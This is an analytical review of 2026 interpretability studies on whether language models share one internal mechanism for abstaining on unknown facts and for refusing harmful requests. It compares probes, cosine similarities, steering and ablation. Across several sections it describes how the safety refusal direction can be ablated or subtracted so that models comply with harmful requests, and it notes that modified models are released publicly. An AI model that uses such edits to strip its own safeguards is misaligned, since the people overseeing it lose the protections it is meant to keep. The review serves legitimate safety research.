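A high cosine between two averages doesn't guarantee that the same boundary separates individual prompts. Son and colleagues therefore trained a probe on one kind of refusal and its controls, then tested it on the other kind without retraining. The table gives the range of accuracies across the six models at the peak layer, where 0.5 is chance.

| Probe trained on | Tested on abstention prompts | Tested on safety prompts |
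|---|---|---|
| Abstention prompts and controls | 0.95 to 0.96 | 0.58 to 0.63 |
| Safety prompts and controls | 0.80 to 0.86 | 0.82 to 0.86 |

The safety probe worked about as well on abstention prompts as on safety prompts. The abstention probe was nearly perfect on abstention prompts but only a little better than guessing on safety prompts. This asymmetry appeared in all six models from the early layers onwards. It also held in the two newer models, in the sets derived from XSTest and in copies trained in the opposite order.

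Son and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to how much each behaviour relies on the shared component. On their account, safety refusal relies on it heavily, so a boundary learned from safety prompts is mostly a general refusal boundary. Abstention depends more on whether the question is answerable, so a boundary learned from abstention prompts doesn't generalise.

A simpler explanation does not require a general refusal boundary. Most abstention prompts name something invented, and their controls name something real, so a probe can reach 96% accuracy by detecting invented names. This would not help it distinguish Sarah Johnson from the management office, since both are real. The safety probe cannot rely on invented names and may instead learn to separate private individuals and sensitive targets from public institutions, which would also lead it to classify Zane Carter correctly.

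A probe's accuracy can also drop on new prompts because its threshold doesn't transfer, even if its direction does. Suppose abstention prompts score about 2 on the abstention probe and their controls about −2, so the probe learns a threshold of 0. If safety prompts score about −1 and their controls −3, the direction still separates them well, but they all fall below the threshold and accuracy is 50%. Son and colleagues report accuracy, whereas the AUROC of the transferred probes, which doesn't depend on a threshold, would show whether the direction or only the threshold fails to transfer.

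### When the grounds separate

A refusal usually gives a reason, such as missing information or a privacy rule. To see where the models' activations start to reflect that reason, Son and colleagues took the part of the last layer's abstention direction that was perpendicular to the bisector, and measured how far each layer's abstention and safety directions pointed along it. Both values stayed near zero until the last few layers, where abstention became positive and safety refusal negative.

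Part of this pattern is built into the method. The sum a + b lies along the bisector and has no remainder, so the remainders of a and b are exact opposites. The two kinds of refusal must therefore land on opposite sides of zero at the last layer, and the "abstention-specific" and "safety-specific" components are two ends of one axis rather than separate signals. Only the layer at which they separate is informative, and even that is less clear-cut than it looks, because the researchers didn't scale the directions to equal length at each layer and longer vectors at later layers would exaggerate a late separation. Most of the divergence still came late in the network when they repeated the analysis with reference directions from other layers.

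In the further-trained copy of Llama 3 8B, the last-layer direction common to abstention and safety refusal promotes "sorry" and "regret" and suppresses "yes" and "sure". The difference between the two directions promotes "Based" and "presently" at the abstention end and "illegal" and "privacy" at the safety end. Because these directions come from the last layer, they partly reflect the word that opens the response, like the direction that promotes "As" in Qwen3-1.7B. The cosine between the abstention and safety directions peaks much earlier in the network, where opening words are less likely to explain the similarity.

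Son and colleagues call their account of these findings "commit-then-specify". The model first commits to refusing through a shared component, and later layers specify whether the reason is missing knowledge or a rule. Their steering results fit this account. In one matched example, the stated reason for refusing was missing information when they added the abstention-specific component, and safety when they added the safety-specific one.

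The order, commit and then specify, is questionable if "specify" means working out the reason. A model can't refuse a question about an invented person unless its activations already represent some problem with the question, and in Gemma 2 2B the latents for unfamiliar names are clearest about a third of the way through the network. The last layers more plausibly produce the wording of the reason. "Commit" may also be too strong for the early layers. The models that Nguyen and colleagues studied leaned increasingly towards answering through about 80% of the layers, even on questions where they went on to abstain. The shared component may be an early sign that a request is doubtful, which later layers may or may not use.

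### Why other studies find almost no overlap

Three other studies from 2026 report much lower cosines. In *Two Refusals or One?*, Aaliyan found a mean of 0.049 across the layers of Llama 3.1 8B, with a maximum of 0.183. Itai and colleagues found a cosine of 0.190 between their most effective abstention and safety directions in Qwen3-4B. Du and Hu found an average of 0.087 between the safety direction and their direction for impossible mathematics and code questions.

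The gap most likely comes from the choice of prompts. The choice of model doesn't explain it, since for Gemma 2 9B Aaliyan reports 0.123 at the layer where the safety signal was strongest, while Son and colleagues report a peak of 0.711. Picking the best layer doesn't explain it either, since Aaliyan's highest value over all layers of Llama 3.1 8B is less than a quarter of the 0.794 for the closely related Llama 3 8B.

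#### Whether the model actually abstains

Son and colleagues kept only prompts that every model refused, so both of their directions contrast refusing with answering. Itai and colleagues contrasted real with fictional entities whether or not the model abstained, so their abstention direction averages over questions the model declined and questions where it confabulated. However, the model always refused their safety prompts.

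A simplified example shows how much this could matter. Let u, h and f be perpendicular unit vectors that stand for an unfamiliar name, a harmful request and a refusal. A model that refuses every harmful request has the safety direction h + f. If it abstains on a share p of the questions about unfamiliar names, the abstention direction is u + p f. The cosine between them is

p / (√2 × √(1 + p²))

The cosine is 0.5 when p = 1, as in a set filtered for refusals, and 0.20 when p = 0.3. The model refuses in the same way in both cases, and only the selection of prompts differs.

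One result suggests this isn't the whole explanation. The direction that Du and Hu derived from the models' own responses to impossible questions had a cosine of only 0.08 with the safety direction. But even the responses that pointed out the problem with the question weren't plain refusals, so they may have had little in common with "I'm sorry, I can't help with that".

#### What the abstention prompts are about

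Son and colleagues' abstention prompts cover sensitive subjects because each one had to match a safety prompt. These subjects include access to personal data, surveillance and forged documents, and 46 of the 213 sets are about hacking, toxic substances, weapons, group violence, fraud campaigns or illegal trade. A model asked how to track down an invented person might refuse because the person doesn't exist, or because tracking people is objectionable. The filter accepted a refusal for any reason, so some of the "abstentions" may be safety refusals.

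The safety direction could also include a signal for missing knowledge, because some of the safety prompts ask for something the model doesn't know. For example, a model has no more information about Sarah Johnson's phone number than about Zane Carter's. The questions that Itai and colleagues used, such as who wrote an invented novel, have no such overlap with harmful requests. The replication on XSTest doesn't settle whether the safety direction includes this signal, because XSTest is also a collection of prompts about safety.

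#### Which prompts serve as the comparison

The cosine between two directions can depend heavily on which dataset the prompts come from. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed 11 directions at the same layer of Gemma 2 9B, including two for general safety refusal, one built from WildGuardMix and the other from CoCoNot. The direction for requests the model can't fulfil, such as transcribing an audio file, had a cosine of 0.297 with the WildGuardMix direction and 0.692 with the CoCoNot direction. The directions for requests that were incomplete, impossible to determine or addressed to the model as if it were human had cosines of 0.13 to 0.31 with the WildGuardMix direction and 0.55 to 0.72 with the CoCoNot direction.

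All four of these groups of requests also came from CoCoNot, and the harmless prompts for all of these directions came from WildGuardMix. Each CoCoNot direction therefore includes any difference in style between the two datasets, which the CoCoNot safety direction shares with the other four. Style isn't the only influence, because the CoCoNot safety direction is closer to the directions for hate speech (0.876) and help with crimes (0.885) from a third dataset, SorryBench, than to any of the other four CoCoNot directions (at most 0.719). None of the 11 directions isolates missing knowledge, so these figures show how sensitive the measurement is but don't estimate the overlap between abstention and safety refusal.

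How researchers process the activations has a similar effect. Du and Hu obtained a cosine of 0.087 after removing the directions along which answerable questions vary the most. Without this step, the average cosine was 0.240 and the highest was 0.781, about as high as anything Son and colleagues found. The removed components accounted for an average of 81% of the unprocessed cosine. Du and Hu attribute the difference to topic, format and sentence structure.

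#### An experiment that would check the explanation

The cosines most plausibly differ because the studies measured different things. The high ones compare two ways of turning down a sensitive request, and the low ones compare an unfamiliar or impossible subject with a harmful one. The studies also differ in their layers and processing, so this is an interpretation. Son and colleagues compared two collections of prompts in the same model with the same method, but both collections draw on safety-related subjects, so the comparison doesn't test this interpretation.

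A researcher could check it in one model, such as Gemma 2 9B, with a single safety direction, layer and token position. The abstention direction would come from four groups of questions about invented entities, each with matched questions about real ones that the model answers. The groups would differ in subject and in what the model does:

| | The model abstains | The model confabulates |
|---|---|---|
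| Sensitive subject (an invented person's phone number) | High cosine on either explanation | High only if the subject causes the overlap |
| Neutral subject (an invented botanist's university) | High only if the act of refusing causes the overlap | Low on either explanation |

The neutral questions on which the model abstains matter most, because no safety policy would cover them. If the direction computed from them has a cosine near 0.7 with the safety direction, the two behaviours share a large component. If the cosine is near 0.1, most of the overlap that Son and colleagues measured came from their sensitive subjects or their controls. To separate those two causes, a researcher would have to repeat the comparison with abstention controls that don't resemble the safety controls, such as questions about famous novels for abstention and household tasks for safety.

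## What changing one kind of refusal does to the other

The effect of an edit depends partly on its size and on whether the model can abstain without the part that the abstention and safety directions share, so comparing the directions isn't enough to predict it. Researchers have therefore changed one behaviour and measured the other, with conflicting results. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing most safety refusals left abstention intact. In Qwen3-4B, steering away from safety refusal also changed how often the model abstained, and in one case the model invented an actress.

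### Ablating each direction in Llama 3.1 8B

Aaliyan ablated the directions for safety refusal and abstention one at a time in Llama 3.1 8B and measured the effect on the other behaviour, varying the strength of the edit and the layers it covered. In the setting that removed the most safety refusal, the refusal rate fell from 0.98 to 0.16, while abstention went from 0.82 to 0.88. The 95% interval for the effect on abstention includes zero, so this isn't evidence of a rise. But if abstention had fallen in the same proportion as safety refusal, it would have dropped to about 0.13.

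Removing safety refusal therefore didn't lead this model to answer the questions it had been abstaining on. However, a model can abstain as often as before and still give more false answers when it does answer, which the abstention rate doesn't measure.

The opposite test was less informative because ablating the abstention direction had little effect on abstention, even though a linear probe separated the two kinds of abstention prompt perfectly on held-out examples. Any safety refusals that remained after the edit therefore can't show whether safety refusal depends on abstention. Che and Li's copying experiment gave a similar result in the same model, Llama 3.1 8B. Both results would make sense if the model has several redundant signals for missing knowledge.

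That redundancy also limits the main result. The data support Aaliyan's conclusion that the same dominant direction doesn't control both behaviours. But if ablating the abstention direction itself barely lowers abstention, ablating a safety direction that contains part of it would also have little effect on abstention, however large that part is. The experiment is good evidence that this edit preserves abstention in Llama 3.1 8B, but much weaker evidence that the two behaviours have separate causes.

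### Subtracting directions in Qwen3-4B

Itai and colleagues steered in both directions and compared three behaviours: abstention on fictional entities, safety refusal, and abstention on ambiguous questions. They used matched pairs of prompts for all three. An ambiguous question might be "When did the film *Casino Royale* come out?", paired with "When did the 2006 film *Casino Royale* come out?" In the safety pairs, both the action and its object change, so a request for a tutorial on picking a lock becomes one on drafting a meal plan.

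They tested each direction on 128 new pairs per behaviour, sampling three responses to each prompt. A second language model labelled each response as an abstention or not, and safety refusals counted as abstentions on the harmful prompts. The main results use steering vectors of length 16, which had the largest effect without garbling many responses.

Steering along one direction often changed the other behaviours too, and these cross-effects were asymmetric:

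| Steering direction | Abstention on fictional entities | Safety refusal | Abstention on ambiguous questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictional entities | Changed | Changed | Changed |
| Safety | Changed | Changed | Changed |
| Ambiguity | Changed | Barely changed | Changed |

In Qwen3-4B, changing either abstention on fictional entities or safety refusal also changed the other. Itai and colleagues warn that an edit meant to reduce excessive abstention could unintentionally weaken safety. The ambiguity direction had almost no effect on safety refusal. It was also the least similar to the safety direction, with a cosine of 0.092, while its cosine with the fictional-entity direction was 0.163.

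Their examples show how the answers changed when they subtracted a direction:

| Direction subtracted | Question | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Who plays Susie Trenton in *When We First Met*? | The model was uncertain and asked for clarification | "Emily Lacey", an invented actress |
| Fictional entities | When did the Eco Tough-Guys last have a no-hitter? | There is no such recognised baseball team | 15 June 2023 |
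| Ambiguity | Who wrote the national anthem of Pineworth? | Pineworth is not a real nation | Stephen R. Donaldson, a novelist |
| Fictional entities | Who is the editor of the *Canberra Times*? | The model couldn't confirm this without current data | An invented editor |

The model writes out its reasoning before it answers, and in the actress example the subtraction changed that reasoning too. Without steering, the model wrote that no character called Susie Trenton came to mind. After the subtraction, it described Trenton as a main character and "verified" the actress's name. The subtraction therefore did more than remove a polite opening such as "I'm sorry". Subtracting the safety direction also made the model comply with a harmful request it had refused.

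Itai and colleagues did not score correctness. The judge decided only whether a response abstained, and they looked at the quality of answers only through examples. This matters little for questions about fictional entities, which have no correct answer, so a response that stops abstaining is almost certainly a confabulation. The gap is serious for questions about real entities, because steering may have replaced correct answers with false ones without changing the abstention or over-abstention rate. The effect of subtracting the safety direction on hallucination is therefore unknown.

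They repeated the steering in Llama 3.2 3B, using vectors of length 0.25 to 8 because the differences between its mean activations were only about a tenth as long. Stronger steering again had larger effects. Their analysis of cross-effects covers only Qwen3-4B, so it doesn't establish the same pattern in Llama models.

### Ablation and subtraction

Aaliyan ablated directions, whereas Itai and colleagues added and subtracted them. This difference alone could produce much of the disagreement. Let a and h be unit vectors for abstention and safety refusal, with cosine c, and suppose a question about an unfamiliar name moves the activation by s along a. That movement has a component of sc along h. Ablating h removes it, which lowers the component along a by sc × c:

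component along a after ablating h = s(1 − c²)

Subtracting a vector of length m along h lowers the component along a by mc, whatever the value of s:

component along a after subtracting mh = s − mc

For a small overlap, c² is much smaller than c, so ablation has very little effect on abstention. A long subtracted vector can still have a large one. The table uses s = 10 as an illustration and m = 16, the length in the Qwen3-4B experiments:

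| Cosine between the directions | Left after ablation | Left after subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.049 (Aaliyan's average for Llama 3.1 8B) | 9.98 | 9.2 |
| 0.190 (Itai and colleagues, Qwen3-4B) | 9.6 | 7.0 |
| 0.794 (Son and colleagues' peak for Llama 3 8B) | 3.7 | −2.7 |

With a cosine of 0.190, ablating the safety direction would remove about 4% of the abstention component, while subtracting it would remove 30%. The subtraction amounts to a push of about 3 against abstention, plus a larger perpendicular push. Itai and colleagues saw noticeable changes even from short pushes, so a push of 3 could plausibly make the model confabulate on some questions where it would otherwise abstain. The formula also fits their control experiment, in which random vectors had no clear effect on abstention. Those vectors had cosines of about 0.02 or less with the abstention direction, which would shift the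 abstention component by only about 0.3.

This arithmetic leaves out what later layers do with the changed activation, but it shows that with a cosine near 0.2, subtraction can have a strong cross-effect while ablation has almost none.

Subtraction can also disrupt the model in other ways. Arditi and colleagues compared the two edits by measuring cross-entropy loss on the 13 models' own responses to 100 harmless instructions. This loss is the average of −log(p), where p is the probability the model gives to each token in those responses. A higher loss means the edit has moved the model further from its normal output. The published figures average 0.19 for the unmodified models, 0.21 after ablation and 0.50 after subtraction, although the two edits removed safety refusal about equally well.

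Their explanation is that harmless prompts already have a low value along the safety direction, so ablation barely changes them, while subtraction moves them to values that the models don't normally produce. A question about an invented actress is harmless too, so this disruption could partly explain the Qwen3-4B result. A random vector of the same length wouldn't reproduce the disruption, because it comes from an extreme value along a direction that the model uses.

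The models also differ in how readily they abstain. In Kazei's tests, Llama 3.2 3B abstained far more readily than the Qwen3 models. If a model answers whenever its abstention score is below zero, an edit that lowers the score by 2 would make a model with a score of 1 answer, but a model with a score of 4 would still abstain. The same overlap could therefore cause confabulation in Qwen and no visible change in Llama. To separate the effect of the edit from that of the model, a researcher could apply both edits to both models, at strengths that remove the same share of safety refusals.

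### Refusals that survive safety ablation

Joad and colleagues steered along and ablated their 11 refusal directions in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B. The directions cover safety refusals and refusals of requests that are incomplete, indeterminate, unsupported (beyond the model's abilities), humanising (addressed to the model as if it were human), or harmless but dangerous-sounding.

Joad and colleagues' test set had 100 prompts that a model should refuse and 100 that it should answer, chosen so that each unmodified model refused exactly half of each group. Strong steering along nearly every direction pushed both refusal rates towards 100%. The main exception was the direction for incomplete requests, which left both rates near 50% in Qwen and raised them to only 65% and 70% in Llama. Accuracy stayed between 47.5% and 53.5% in all 33 combinations of model and direction, because steering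 added about as many unjustified refusals as justified ones. Joad and colleagues report the same trade-off with weaker steering.

Steering along the direction for incomplete requests made the models refuse with short expressions of confusion, while the directions for general safety made them refer to harm or illegality. Joad and colleagues conclude that the directions mostly determine the style of a refusal, and that steering works like a single control for how often the model refuses.

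The similar rates are weak evidence for a shared mechanism, especially at the highest steering strengths. If steering makes a model refuse everything, the refusal rate is 100% on both groups of prompts, whichever direction caused it. Adding the directions shows that each can cause refusals, but not that ordinary refusals depend on either. The same limit applies to Son and colleagues, who found a large component shared by abstention and safety refusal. As Itai and colleagues point out, they only added directions on prompts that the models would otherwise answer.

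Ablating a direction is a better test of whether refusals depend on it. When Joad and colleagues ablated the general safety direction, refusals of safety-related prompts collapsed, but the refusal rate for incomplete, indeterminate, unsupported and humanising requests was still roughly 0.3 to 0.5. They conclude that these refusals rely on additional components that the safety direction doesn't capture.

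The share of refusals unrelated to safety that survived removal of the safety direction depends on the starting rate. In the set of 200 prompts, the unmodified models refused 50% of what they should refuse, and a rate of 0.3 to 0.5 is a modest fall from that or none. If the 0.3 to 0.5 instead covers only prompts that the models originally refused, half or more of those refusals disappeared. In that case, the safety direction contributes a lot to refusals unrelated to safety, though it isn't their only cause.

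A second set of ablation results complicates the picture. Joad and colleagues measured what share of the originally refused prompts, pooled across categories, a model no longer refused after the ablation:

| Direction ablated | Qwen 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| General safety | 12.5% | 14.1% | 1.8% |
| Incomplete, indeterminate, unsupported or humanising requests (range of four directions) | 0.9% to 2.6% | 14.5% to 22.3% | 0% to 3.1% |
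| One direction computed from a mixture of all 11 categories | 87.1% | 69.5% | 81.1% |

The first row is hard to reconcile with a collapse of safety refusals, particularly in Gemma. In Llama, ablating any of the four directions unrelated to safety removed at least as many refusals as ablating the general safety direction, which suggests some overlap. In Qwen and Gemma, ablating most single directions removed so few refusals that we can infer little about whether one kind of refusal depends on another.

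The mixed direction was much more effective. Joad and colleagues take this as evidence that the 11 kinds of refusal share a substantial component that a single-category direction captures poorly. Removing safety refusal may therefore leave other refusals mostly in place if the direction comes only from harmful prompts, but can remove many of them if it comes from a broad mixture. None of the 11 categories isolates missing knowledge, so these results show how easily other refusals can disappear, but not how often a model would start inventing facts about obscure people.

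Itai and colleagues found an advantage to using matched prompts in Qwen3-4B. A study that uses loosely matched prompts could therefore find that changing one kind of refusal doesn't affect the other simply because its directions were weaker.

### Truthfulness after safety ablation

The most consistent evidence of a side effect comes from TruthfulQA, the benchmark of common misconceptions. After Arditi and colleagues removed the safety refusal direction from the weights of 13 models, the TruthfulQA score fell in every one, by 1.0 to 5.9 points and by 3.2 on average. The loss was smaller in the larger models of every family:

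| Family | Fall in TruthfulQA score, smallest to largest model (points) |
|---|---|
| Qwen (1.8B, 7B, 14B, 72B) | 4.6, 3.7, 2.5, 1.4 |
| Yi (6B, 34B) | 5.9, 3.5 |
| Gemma (2B, 7B) | 5.4, 2.4 |
| Llama 2 (7B, 13B, 70B) | 3.7, 1.4, 1.0 |
| Llama 3 (8B, 70B) | 3.4, 2.3 |

In newer models, side effects don't fade with size as this pattern might suggest. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* reports the same kind of ablation in seven models. Gemma 2 lost 8.0 points at 2 billion parameters and 8.3 at 9 billion, while Qwen2.5 lost 3.6 at 1.5 billion and 7.5 at 14 billion. Model size is therefore a poor explanation for the conflicting results on abstention, especially since the models in the Aaliyan and Itai experiments differ in size only by a factor of two to three.

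The loss also depends on which direction the researchers remove. In the same seven models, the researchers compared the difference-in-means direction with a second refusal direction found by another method. Removing the second direction lowered TruthfulQA scores by 3.1 points on average, compared with 5.6 for the first, so some of the damage from removing the first direction wasn't necessary to remove refusal.

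Arditi and colleagues attribute the drop on TruthfulQA to the benchmark's subject matter, which includes misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracies. In their example, the unmodified Llama 3 8B was asked why the government lies about the truth that UFOs are alien ships, and it rejected the premise. The ablated version acknowledged that there was no definitive proof, but then listed reasons why a government might hide the truth. Their explanation is plausible, since a model trained to be careful with conspiracy theories may reject them using some of the same mechanisms it uses for refusal. They also note that earlier work found a similar drop after fine-tuning away a model's safety behaviour.

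If sensitive subjects fully explained the loss, it should be concentrated in questions about those subjects and largely absent from questions about, say, nutrition or proverbs. A loss spread evenly across subjects would suggest that the model had become less likely to contradict the user in general. Gao and colleagues' H-Neurons give some support for such a general tendency, because amplifying these neurons made models both accept false premises and comply with harmful requests.

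Neither explanation implies that safety ablation causes confabulation. Arditi and colleagues ran TruthfulQA with the settings of a public leaderboard, which score the share of probability that the model gives to the true statements in a fixed list of true and false ones. The model doesn't write an answer, so it can't abstain, and the test can't detect a fall in abstention. Many of the false statements are also popular misconceptions, so a model that favours them isn't necessarily confabulating.

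Arditi and colleagues have evidence that ablation changes how models respond to misleading claims, but it seems to leave most of their stored knowledge intact. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and university subjects, the 13 models lost about half a point on average, and only Qwen 7B and Yi 34B lost more than one.

Ablation can do more damage in models that reason at length before answering. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) ablated the refusal direction in four such models and generally found lower scores on competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions and a set of difficult reasoning tasks. They suggest that the direction is partly entangled with general ability. In these models, a rise in wrong answers after safety ablation could come from worse reasoning as well as from the model abstaining less. An experiment has to count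 the two separately, because only a drop in abstention would suggest that abstention and safety refusal share a cause.

### Publicly released models without safety refusals

Third parties have removed the safety refusal direction from some open models, and anyone can download the modified versions. Their users are the most likely to experience the side effects, but no published study seems to have compared the modified models with the originals on both factual accuracy and abstention.

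*Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) tested whether removing refusals changes how a model expresses uncertainty. It compared Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 30B with released versions that one third party had modified to remove refusals. Each of the four models predicted whether the prices of 60 Polish shares would rise or fall over 18 weeks, five times for each share and week, making 21,600 predictions in all. The instructions required a choice between up and down, so the models couldn't abstain. Because the unmodified models never refused, the differences between the versions are side effects of the modification rather than a result of fewer refusals.

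The modified models predicted a rise more often, by 12.2 percentage points in Gemma and 7.4 in Qwen. Fafuła had registered this hypothesis before collecting the data. The results on uncertainty are exploratory:

| | Gemma 4 26B, original → modified | Qwen3 30B, original → modified |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty words per 100 words of self-criticism | 3.68 → 2.73 | 3.46 → 1.29 |
| Change in average stated confidence (scale of 0 to 1) | −0.008 | +0.109 |

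In the self-criticism, each model had to write a sentence arguing against its own prediction. Both modified models used fewer words for risk and doubt in that sentence, but more concessions such as "although". Fafuła compiled the word list after data collection had started. The two models' stated confidence changed in opposite directions, which shows that vocabulary alone is a poor measure of how much uncertainty a model expresses.

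The change probably made Qwen's calibration worse. All the models were about as accurate as a coin flip, and even the original Qwen almost never stated a confidence of 0.6 or lower. If accuracy stayed the same, raising average confidence by 0.109 would widen the already large gap between confidence and accuracy by about 11 percentage points. Gemma's confidence fell by less than one point, which would be a negligible improvement. Both results come from forecasts that nobody could make reliably, so they may not apply to factual questions that the original model could answer or would have abstained on.

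When released models are compared, the modified version may also differ from the original in more than the removed direction. In Fafuła's first run, the modified Gemma came with an outdated file for formatting conversations, which garbled the instructions. Fafuła discarded that run and repeated it with the original file. In an earlier pilot, the two versions were also compressed differently. The pilot's main finding was that the modified version expressed less doubt, but this didn't hold in the same form when both versions ran uncompressed.

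Compression alone needn't change the directions much. When Aaliyan compressed Llama 3.1 8B to 4 bits per weight, the safety direction had a cosine similarity of 0.994 with the original, and the abstention direction 0.978. But someone comparing a compressed model with an uncompressed one, or two models with different formatting files, could still wrongly attribute a change in confabulation to the missing safety refusals.
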